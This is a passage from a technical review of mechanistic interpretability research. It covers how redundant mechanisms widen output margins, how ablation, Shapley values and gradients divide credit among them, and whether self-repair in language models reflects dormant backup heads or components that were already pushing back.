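which falls to zero once the margin $m$ reaches a cap $M$. Researchers could train networks from the same initial weights with different caps. If extra frequencies exist mainly to widen the margin, networks with a low cap should have fewer of them. Any spare frequencies that remained would need another explanation.

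Ordinary weight decay would spoil this test, because using several frequencies lets the network reach even a small margin with the smallest weight norm. In a homogeneous network, raising the cap would scale up the weights of that solution without changing its frequencies.

Holding the weight norm fixed, as Truong did, would avoid the problem. A network could then reach a higher cap only by using its weights better, for example by adding a frequency. Training on every pair of numbers would also help, because a failure to generalise couldn't then affect the count.

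A loss with a fixed target seems simpler, but the usual target creates a different problem. Squared-error training often asks for an output of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. If $z$ is the distance from the right answer, an identity that He and colleagues use in their proof lets us write this target as

$$\mathbb{1}(z=0) = \frac{1}{p}+\frac{2}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kz}{p}\right).$$

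Every frequency appears in the target with the same amplitude, so at modulus 113 each of the 56 frequencies removes an equal share of the squared error. A network could therefore learn them all just to match the target, even if nothing rewarded a wide margin.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that solve the task using every frequency, and it treats cross-entropy as optional. Finding every frequency in a network trained with squared error would therefore not count against the margin explanation.

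Nobody seems to have published an experiment that caps the margin. The closest result comes from a network that Sager and colleagues trained with deep feedback control, using a fixed target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. It needed an average of 9.3 frequencies to recover 95% of its accuracy, compared with 6.7 for ordinary training, even though its margin was about a ninth as wide. That looks like evidence against the margin explanation, but the target itself rewards extra frequencies, and the learning rule was also different.

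## How should credit be divided when mechanisms overlap?

The credit each mechanism gets depends on what we measure. Suppose three mechanisms each add 2 to the margin between two answers that would otherwise be tied, for a total margin of 6. Removing one leaves accuracy at 100% and lowers the margin by 2 and the probability of the right answer by only 0.016. But any one of them alone would have raised that probability by 0.38.

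The table shows what a mechanism contributes when none, one or two of the others are already active.

| Quantity | None active | One active | Two active | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.381 | 0.101 | 0.016 | 0.166 |
| Reduction in loss | 0.566 | 0.109 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Accuracy, starting from a coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

The three mechanisms have equal effects on the logits, so the differences within each row come only from the order in which we add the mechanisms. The order affects every quantity except the margin.

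### Ablation, attribution and Shapley values

Leave-one-out ablation removes one mechanism at a time from the full network, so it measures each mechanism's contribution when all the others are active. In this example, the three effects add up to the whole margin, but to only 9% of the gain in probability and none of the gain in accuracy. Yet removing all three mechanisms together would reduce the network to chance accuracy.

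Direct logit attribution credits each mechanism with what it writes to the logits, which is 2 here. It doesn't undercount redundant mechanisms, but it gives an exact copy of another mechanism the same credit as a mechanism that adds new evidence. It also doesn't show whether the answer would still be right without the contribution.

Shapley values average over every order in which the mechanisms could be added. If $v(C)$ is the measured quantity when only the mechanisms in $C$ are active, mechanism $i$ out of $n$ receives

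$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the full set. These are the averages in the last column of the table. The shares always add up to the total effect, so each of the three mechanisms gets a third of the gain in accuracy. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses this formula to divide an attention head's effect among its three kinds of input (queries, keys and values), running the head with every combination of original and corrupted inputs.

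Shapley values for accuracy depend on how a researcher divides the network into parts. If two mechanisms each add 2 to the margin, each gets half the credit for accuracy. If we then count one of them as two components that each add 1, all three parts get a third, so the other mechanism loses credit even though it hasn't changed. If we divide the margin instead of accuracy, that mechanism gets 2 either way.

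The averages can also hide how components work together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head scored −0.05 when tested alone with activation patching (copying activations from one run into another), but 0.59 for its effects in combination with other heads. The full set of tests took 21 minutes on one processor. Testing every combination of the model's 144 heads would take about $2\times10^{43}$ runs, so larger studies need approximations.

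### Why gradients vanish at wide margins

Gradient methods estimate the effects of many components in one backward pass. They multiply each component's contribution by the slope of the output, which works well if the slope stays about the same when the component is removed.

For a probability, it doesn't. With two answers, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the margin $m$ is

$$\frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p).$$

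The slope of the probability is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. In the example, a gradient method would therefore credit each mechanism with only 0.005, which is about a third of the leave-one-out effect and 3% of the Shapley value. This credit is small because the probability has saturated, and adding more mechanisms would make all the estimates smaller.

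Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input. If the path raises all three contributions together from zero, each mechanism gets 0.166, the same as its Shapley value. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that the method follows from axioms about attribution, but that many variants researchers apply to internal components aren't guaranteed to satisfy those axioms.

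Measuring the margin avoids saturation at the output, because the margin's slope with respect to each contribution is 1 however wide it gets. Saturation can still occur inside the network, because attention heads also use softmax to weight the information they take from each token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that saturated attention can make gradients a poor guide to larger changes.

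In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer to measure effects with logit differences. They point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value. With accuracy, a component that happens to push the correct answer into first place can seem solely responsible for it. Logit differences are also unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally, such as those that only recognise that the next word is a name.

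The choice between probability and logit difference can change which part of a model looks important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the last token of the subject looked more important under probability than under logit difference in an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They also explain why probability can miss components that oppose the right answer. At a margin of 6, for instance, the probability is already close to 1, so removing a component that subtracts 2 from the margin raises the probability by only 0.002.

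Logit differences can mislead too. If a corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, any patch that damages the model indiscriminately may lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits of both answers separately.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers faced the same problem long before neural networks existed. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it. If something counts as a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it, then neither rock caused the bottle to break.

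Overlapping mechanisms are an example of overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that the term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that overdetermination can lead interpretability researchers to miss redundant components, because most of their methods remove one component at a time.

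In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can reach it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle only if Suzy's had missed. Attention heads that take over when others are ablated work similarly, and ablating single components will not reveal them while the main component is intact.

The three mechanisms in our example overdetermine the right answer but not the margin, which falls whenever we remove one of them. Mueller concedes that causes in neural networks usually add up like this, so each has a measurable effect. However, researchers often keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, which reduces a continuous measurement to a yes-or-no result. If networks represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, this practice will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

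Mueller suggests testing components by removing them where they are active and activating them where they are not. More varied prompts can also help. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may both support country names, and they will look interchangeable on prompts that contain both kinds of terms.

### AND, OR and additive gates

In activation patching, researchers can either corrupt one component in a clean run to test whether it is necessary for the right answer, or restore one component in a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back.

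Chen and colleagues built a small model that shows why the results can differ. Two attention heads send signals to a third component, which combines them as an AND gate, an OR gate or an additive gate (their ADDER). If $x$ is the sum of the two signals, and each signal is 1 when active and 0 when removed, the outputs are:

| Gate | Output | No signals | One signal | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
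| AND | $\max(0, x-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | $1-\max(0, 1-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Corrupting part of a clean run removes one of the two signals, which lowers the output of the AND gate and the additive gate by 1 but doesn't change the OR gate's output. Restoring part of a corrupted run adds one signal where there were none, which raises the output of the OR gate and the additive gate but not the AND gate.

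A search that corrupts a clean run can miss one or both inputs to an OR gate. A greedy search keeps only one input, and which one depends on the order of testing. A gradient method finds neither, because the gate's output is flat when both inputs are active.

Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They classified a connection as AND if they found it only by corrupting, as OR if they found it only by restoring, and as additive if they found it both ways. They then measured how much the receiving component affected the model's output, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions).

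| Gate | Both inputs kept | One input removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0 |

The classification partly guarantees this pattern, since a connection counts as OR only if the search that corrupts a clean run didn't pick it. The components' known roles are better evidence. The inputs to an OR gate almost always did the same job, while the inputs to an AND gate usually did different ones. Additive gates contributed the most to the output.

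Additive support can also look like an OR gate if the measure saturates. In our three-mechanism example, removing one mechanism from the full network lowers the probability by 0.016, while adding one to a network with none raises it by 0.38. A researcher measuring probability could easily miss the first effect, find the second, and so classify the mechanisms as inputs to an OR gate. The margin changes by 2 in both cases, which shows that the mechanisms are additive. KL divergence saturates in much the same way as probability, so some of the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found may be additive mechanisms that widen the margin.

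### What circuit searches leave behind

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself, and complete if removing it from the model destroys that behaviour. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit needs every input to the AND and additive gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs every input to the OR and additive gates but only one to each AND gate. Searching for a small faithful circuit therefore favours leaving out redundant parts.

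The table compares three search methods on GPT-2 small, which use corruption, restoration or both. It shows the model's accuracy after each method's circuit of 5,000 connections is removed, so a lower number means a more complete circuit.

| Search method | Corrupting | Restoring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Gradient estimates | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Learned mask | 21% | 11% | 11% |

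The gradient method improved the most, as we would expect if it had been missing both inputs to each OR gate. Restoration alone accounted for most of the gain, but its circuits were less faithful because it misses inputs to AND gates. Searches that combined restoration and corruption were about as faithful as those that used only corruption, or more so.

Completeness matters most when the goal is to remove a behaviour. In a small test, Chen and colleagues found circuits for producing harmful responses and removed them from the model. Its accuracy at reproducing those responses fell from 93% to about 30% when two standard methods found the circuits, and to 13% when the combined search did.

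### Several circuits can pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and 85 circuits had perfect accuracy. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 536 ways.

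The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the number of separate mechanisms. A circuit did not have to be minimal, so adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produced another working circuit. With seven optional connections, a single mechanism yields 128 circuits. The test also checked only whether the outputs were right, so circuits with very different margins could pass.

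*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks and on simpler tasks. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for circuits while penalising any overlap with those it had already found. In GPT-2, the search produced two circuits for identifying the indirect object, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each had 100% accuracy with everything else set to zero. Another circuit had three connections, and the search could still find good circuits after any one of the three was removed.

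Removing either of the two larger circuits reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, even though most of the other circuit remained. Some of the 96 shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the model, when it isn't set to zero, may interfere with the surviving circuit. Either way, two circuits that each work in isolation can't necessarily replace each other in the intact model.

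### How much of this is redundancy?

Redundancy explains part of the variation between circuits, but researchers' choices can produce a lot of it even when the model stays the same. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned the same map of a model's internal connections with nine combinations of thresholds. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only about a third of their combined connections. The connections that appeared in every circuit made up a circuit about one-fortieth the size of all nine combined. The choice of data also matters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

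Makou and colleagues, whose 75 circuits mostly shared a common core, checked whether their method could tell different mechanisms apart. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised answer after another. The method correctly found different circuits for the two behaviours. This makes it more likely that the varied circuits in their copying experiments reflected one mechanism. Makou and colleagues suggest that redundant paths let a greedy search discard different connections on different runs.

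Chen and colleagues provide a rough test of that explanation. If the variation comes from arbitrary choices between inputs to OR gates, a combined search that keeps all the inputs should vary less between runs. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, combining reduced the average difference between two runs by 22 connections for greedy search, 5 for gradient estimates and 90 for a learned mask. The last figure probably overstates the role of redundancy, because the combined version averages two masks, which would reduce random variation anyway.

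### Testing every subset

Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on overlapping components. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires, and tested all 4,096 subsets of 12-neuron groups in three smaller models.

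Each question had two steps. One question led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question about the first step alone, such as one whose answer was "Simba". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

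The effects were nearly additive. A scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation across subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs clearly departed from simple addition. The joint effects were about a fifth smaller than the plain sums, so the individual effects overlapped somewhat.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a wider margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory.

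Separate subsets of neurons could each reverse the model's answer simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons can lower the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons can reverse the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, reversing the answer takes nine neurons, so any two such sets must overlap. The separate subsets are therefore different ways to reverse a weak preference, and don't show that the model had spare mechanisms supporting the original answer.

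Yavuz also shows how the replacement value can affect credit. In a simpler experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, and their individual effects were almost perfectly additive. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model depended on their signal to answer well, but the experiment gave no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city.

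### Necessary and sufficient sets

Researchers need to remove several mechanisms at once to find out how many are spare. Suppose again that three mechanisms each add 2, but the rest of the network now favours the wrong answer. A set of mechanisms is sufficient if the network still gives the right answer when the others are removed. A set is blocking if removing it makes the answer wrong, which means at least part of that set must be present for the network to answer correctly.

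| Wrong answer's lead without the mechanisms | Margin with all three | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest blocking set | Shapley share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Any one | All three | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | Any two | Any two | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | All three | Any one | 1/3 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row. Leave-one-out accuracy identifies the last row, where removing any one mechanism makes the answer wrong, but it can't distinguish the other two. Removing mechanisms in pairs does distinguish them. The margin does too if we know that each mechanism adds 2, because a margin of 5 stays positive after two removals, while a margin of 3 stays positive after only one.

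It therefore makes sense to report the margin alongside accuracy, and to ablate components both one at a time and together. Testing every combination is feasible for about a dozen components. For larger groups, researchers can start with components that seem to do the same job and remove them cumulatively. If the contributions are additive, the margin should fall steadily while accuracy stays level until the margin reaches zero.

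Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that if adding components never breaks a working circuit, the smallest sufficient set is the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set. In the last row of the table, each of the three mechanisms is a blocking set by itself, so a sufficient set must contain all three.

The condition can fail when components cancel. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a three-part circuit in which two parts cancel each other. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. If the parts were ablated one at a time, all three would seem necessary, although the third is enough on its own.

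Their experiments also show that a circuit may be sufficient only for the inputs on which researchers tested it. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, circuits found by testing sample images had about 13 neurons, but only 19% of them stayed close to the full network's output under every small change to those images. Circuits proven to stay close had about 16 neurons, and each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for those found by testing samples.

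## Do other components step in after an ablation, or were they already pushing back?

When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components often change their outputs in ways that offset part of the damage. This effect, called self-repair, makes ablations harder to interpret, and researchers disagree about how it happens. One view is that removing a component activates dormant backups. The other is that some later components were already counteracting the removed signal, and do so less once it is gone.

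### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when all later components can react. The direct effect is the change that would occur if they all kept their original outputs. Compensation is the difference between the two. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes in the rest of the network have made up the other 0.3.

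Suppose component A adds 3 to the margin, and a later component B also affects it. The table shows three things that could happen to B when a researcher removes A.

| Arrangement | B's contribution before | B's contribution after | Direct effect | Total effect | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain redundancy | +3 | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | +2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Counterweight | −2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

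Plain redundancy, as with the exact copies described earlier, involves no compensation because B doesn't change.

The dormant backup and the counterweight compensate by the same amount, so we cannot tell them apart by removing A unless we also know what B was doing beforehand. In the intact network, a redundant mechanism widens the margin, a dormant backup does not change it, and a counterweight narrows it. An answer that stays the same after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that redundant mechanisms were widening the margin.

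### How researchers found self-repair

Rushing and Nanda trace the discovery to Wang and colleagues, who in 2022 were mapping how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. After they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads copied it instead. They called these other heads backup name movers.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also damage later layers that depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

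The model had trained without dropout, so practice at coping with missing neurons can't explain its self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues also noticed that the late feed-forward layers lowered the predicted token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after an ablation. Their paper therefore contains some examples that resemble backups and others that resemble counterweights.

Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. They traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons, which differed between prompts. These neurons erase some of a head's contribution in the intact model and erase less when the head is ablated. Another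 part of the repair came from normalisation, and they doubted that any single mechanism explained the whole effect.

### Repair by normalisation

The final normalisation step divides the vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. If no other component reacts, the correct token's logit changes by

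$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect.

Even a small change in length can matter. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation has made up more than half of the loss, even though no other component changed its output.

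Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, though the amount depends on what replaces the ablated output. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens it supported most. $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

These estimates are for a single logit. Normalisation does less to restore a margin, because it also enlarges the wrong answers' logits. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.05 to a margin of 2.5.

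### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

In the earlier sentence about Mary and John, the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Early heads in GPT-2 small detect that John appears twice and pass this information on. Three name movers then attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise its logit. Eight backup name movers also attend to "Mary", while two negative name movers lower its logit. In this task, the margin is Mary's logit minus John's.

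In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the margin fell when they removed these heads separately and together. With no heads removed, the margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Separate effects added together | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Plain redundancy can't explain this, because the effects of fixed contributions would add up. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects did roughly add up. About half the margin remained without the original eleven heads, so other parts of the network also support the right answer.

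Gong and colleagues interpret the backups as dormant components that become important when the name movers are removed. On this reading, a circuit that explains the intact model can be incomplete once a researcher ablates parts of it.

### Ablating each head twice

A perfectly dormant backup works like one input to an OR gate. Ablating it alone doesn't change the output, so it looks like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always tell the two apart.

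Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main components. If $z$ stands for the logits and the subscript lists what has been removed, the two effects of candidate $u$ are

$$\delta_u = z_{\emptyset} - z_{u}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_{S} - z_{S\cup u},$$

where $S$ is the set of main components. The score is the increase in the size of the effect:

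$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Changes to the logits of likely tokens therefore count more, and raising every logit equally does not affect $\mathcal{E}$.

The change in a head's effect also has an exact interpretation in terms of interactions:

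$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}.$$

For two components, the interaction $I$ is their joint effect minus their separate effects. For a larger group, it is the part of the joint effect that the smaller groups inside it don't explain. With three name movers, seven interactions involve the candidate head and at least one name mover. The method measures their sum directly. For 141 candidate heads, this takes 283 model evaluations, while measuring the pairwise interactions alone would take 567.

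The score ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best standard attribution score from the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so it matters that the score compares the model before and after the removal. Holding normalisation fixed raised the score's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the result. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40.

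However, the backups were easier to find in the intact model than the comparison with attribution suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.93, without removing anything. The method also worked less well on other tasks. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven of them.

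The score is also designed to find backups rather than counterweights. In the earlier example, removing the dormant backup has no effect on the margin while A is present but changes it by 2 once A is gone. If we measure size by squaring, its score is +4. Removing the counterweight changes the margin by 2 while A is present but has no effect once A is gone, so its score is −4. Both compensate equally for the loss of A, but the score would rank the backup near the top and the counterweight near the bottom.

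### Every ablation has a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair looks like backups activating because researchers usually compare only two states, with a component and without it. That comparison can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response, so the paper varies the strength of the main signal.

They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%.

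The dose $\lambda$ describes how much of the original signal remains. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Ordinary ablations also have doses, but researchers don't choose them. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The halfway point is 5, so setting the activation to zero is a dose of −1.67, which goes further than replacing it with the activation from the false statement. Replacing activations with their average gives a dose near zero for a typical pair, but the dose can be far larger when a neuron responds almost equally to both statements. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

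### Counterweights and the dose law

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the margin. They did this by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had moved the core by the same amount in the opposite direction. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

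The constant, own, is the component's contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and the slope $\gamma$ is its response to that signal. A component is a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if its slope is negative.

In one Mistral neuron, own is −0.39 and $\gamma$ is −0.40. On the line, its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of zero and about zero at a dose of −1. If we measured only the change from the intact model to a dose of zero, the neuron would seem to add 0.40 to the margin. It opposes the right answer in both cases, but less at a dose of zero.

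Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, with 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Those proportions may not apply to other components, since every direction tested had a recognisable connection to the task.

The straight line also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses left out of the fit, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But a slight curve predicted them better, and the response levelled off when the dose went much below −1. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gradual response than for an exactly linear one.

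Two further results suggest that the response exists before any ablation. The pretrained versions of all four models showed it too, so fine-tuning did not create it. The weights also partly predicted its strength. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, this alignment doesn't distinguish relays from counterweights, and it predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

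Ahmad and colleagues audited three neurons, each from a different model, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with an opposing one instead of deleting it. The replacement often lengthened the final vector, and they say the 4.5% limit doesn't carry over to deletions.

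They then tested the law on the indirect-object circuit by varying the dose of two of the three name movers and measuring ten known heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights: the third name mover, one of the negative name movers and five heads they classify as backups. The negative name mover, head 7 in layer 10, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers support "Mary" less strongly.

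### Where the two views conflict

The disagreement is mainly about how a component would react to a small change in the main signal. A dormant backup wouldn't react until the signal was weak enough to activate it, while a counterweight would react from the start, in proportion to the change.

The word "counterweight" can overstate the conflict. Ahmad and colleagues define the term by the slope, so a head can support the right answer in the intact model and still be a counterweight if it supports that answer more when the main signal weakens. The backups in the indirect-object circuit behave this way. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin before and after removing the three name movers.

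| Contribution from | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(Components other than attention heads supply the rest of the margin.)

The backups already provided about a fifth of the intact margin, so as a group they were not fully dormant. They were partly redundant in the plain sense, and their contribution tripled after the ablation. This fits either view, since the backups could have been partly dormant or could have had a positive contribution of their own and a negative slope.

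The other 133 heads are harder to explain with backups alone. Their combined contribution started out negative and rose by 1.16, slightly more than the backups' 1.11. Much of that rise could come from counterweights, including the negative name movers, but the total doesn't show which heads were responsible.

After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues also froze groups of heads at their original outputs so that these heads could not react. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Compensation in this circuit is about 2.24 (a direct effect of 2.52 minus a total effect of 0.28), so the backups' reaction seems to account for roughly a quarter of it. Freezing the eight heads whose direct contributions had grown the most lowered the margin by 1.62. This group repeatedly included head 7 in layer 10, the strongest counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues found.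 When frozen, this head keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength. These losses are not exact shares of the compensation, because freezing a head also affects the heads after it.

The best evidence on how the backups react comes from an experiment in which Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Margin | Further loss from ablating a backup |
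|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 |

The backups' importance grew by almost the same amount at each step. If they responded only once the name movers had failed, their importance should have stayed flat at first. Gong and colleagues describe the result as graded recruitment, but it is also close to what the dose law predicts. In this circuit, the evidence therefore favours a response that already exists in the intact model, at least for the backups on average.

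Averages could still hide individual heads that behave like switches. Among their examples of dormant backups, Gong and colleagues examine head 6 in layer 10 most closely. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head, as we might expect if it reacts only to a larger loss. But they changed only two of the name movers and measured total effects instead of direct contributions, so the difference may come from the methods.

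### Experiments that could separate them

The simplest test would be to strengthen the name movers' signal beyond its usual level. A counterweight's contribution should then fall, while a dormant backup's should stay the same, because the normal signal already keeps it inactive. Neither series of doses included this test. Gong and colleagues only weakened the name movers, and Ahmad and colleagues started from the normal signal and moved towards the opposite one.

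Applying both methods to the same heads with the same intervention would also help. Researchers could weaken all three name movers in small steps, measure every later head at each step, and then freeze the heads one at a time to see which are responsible for the repair. Holding normalisation fixed throughout would prevent changes in the logit scale from affecting the comparison.

Ahmad and colleagues say their view would fail in any setting where a component hardly responds to the main signal in the intact model but compensates once a researcher ablates it. They acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out such components. A network could also contain both these components and ones that were already pushing back, in which case it would be useful to measure how much of the compensation each kind provides.

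## Does a wide margin mean the answer is likely to be right?

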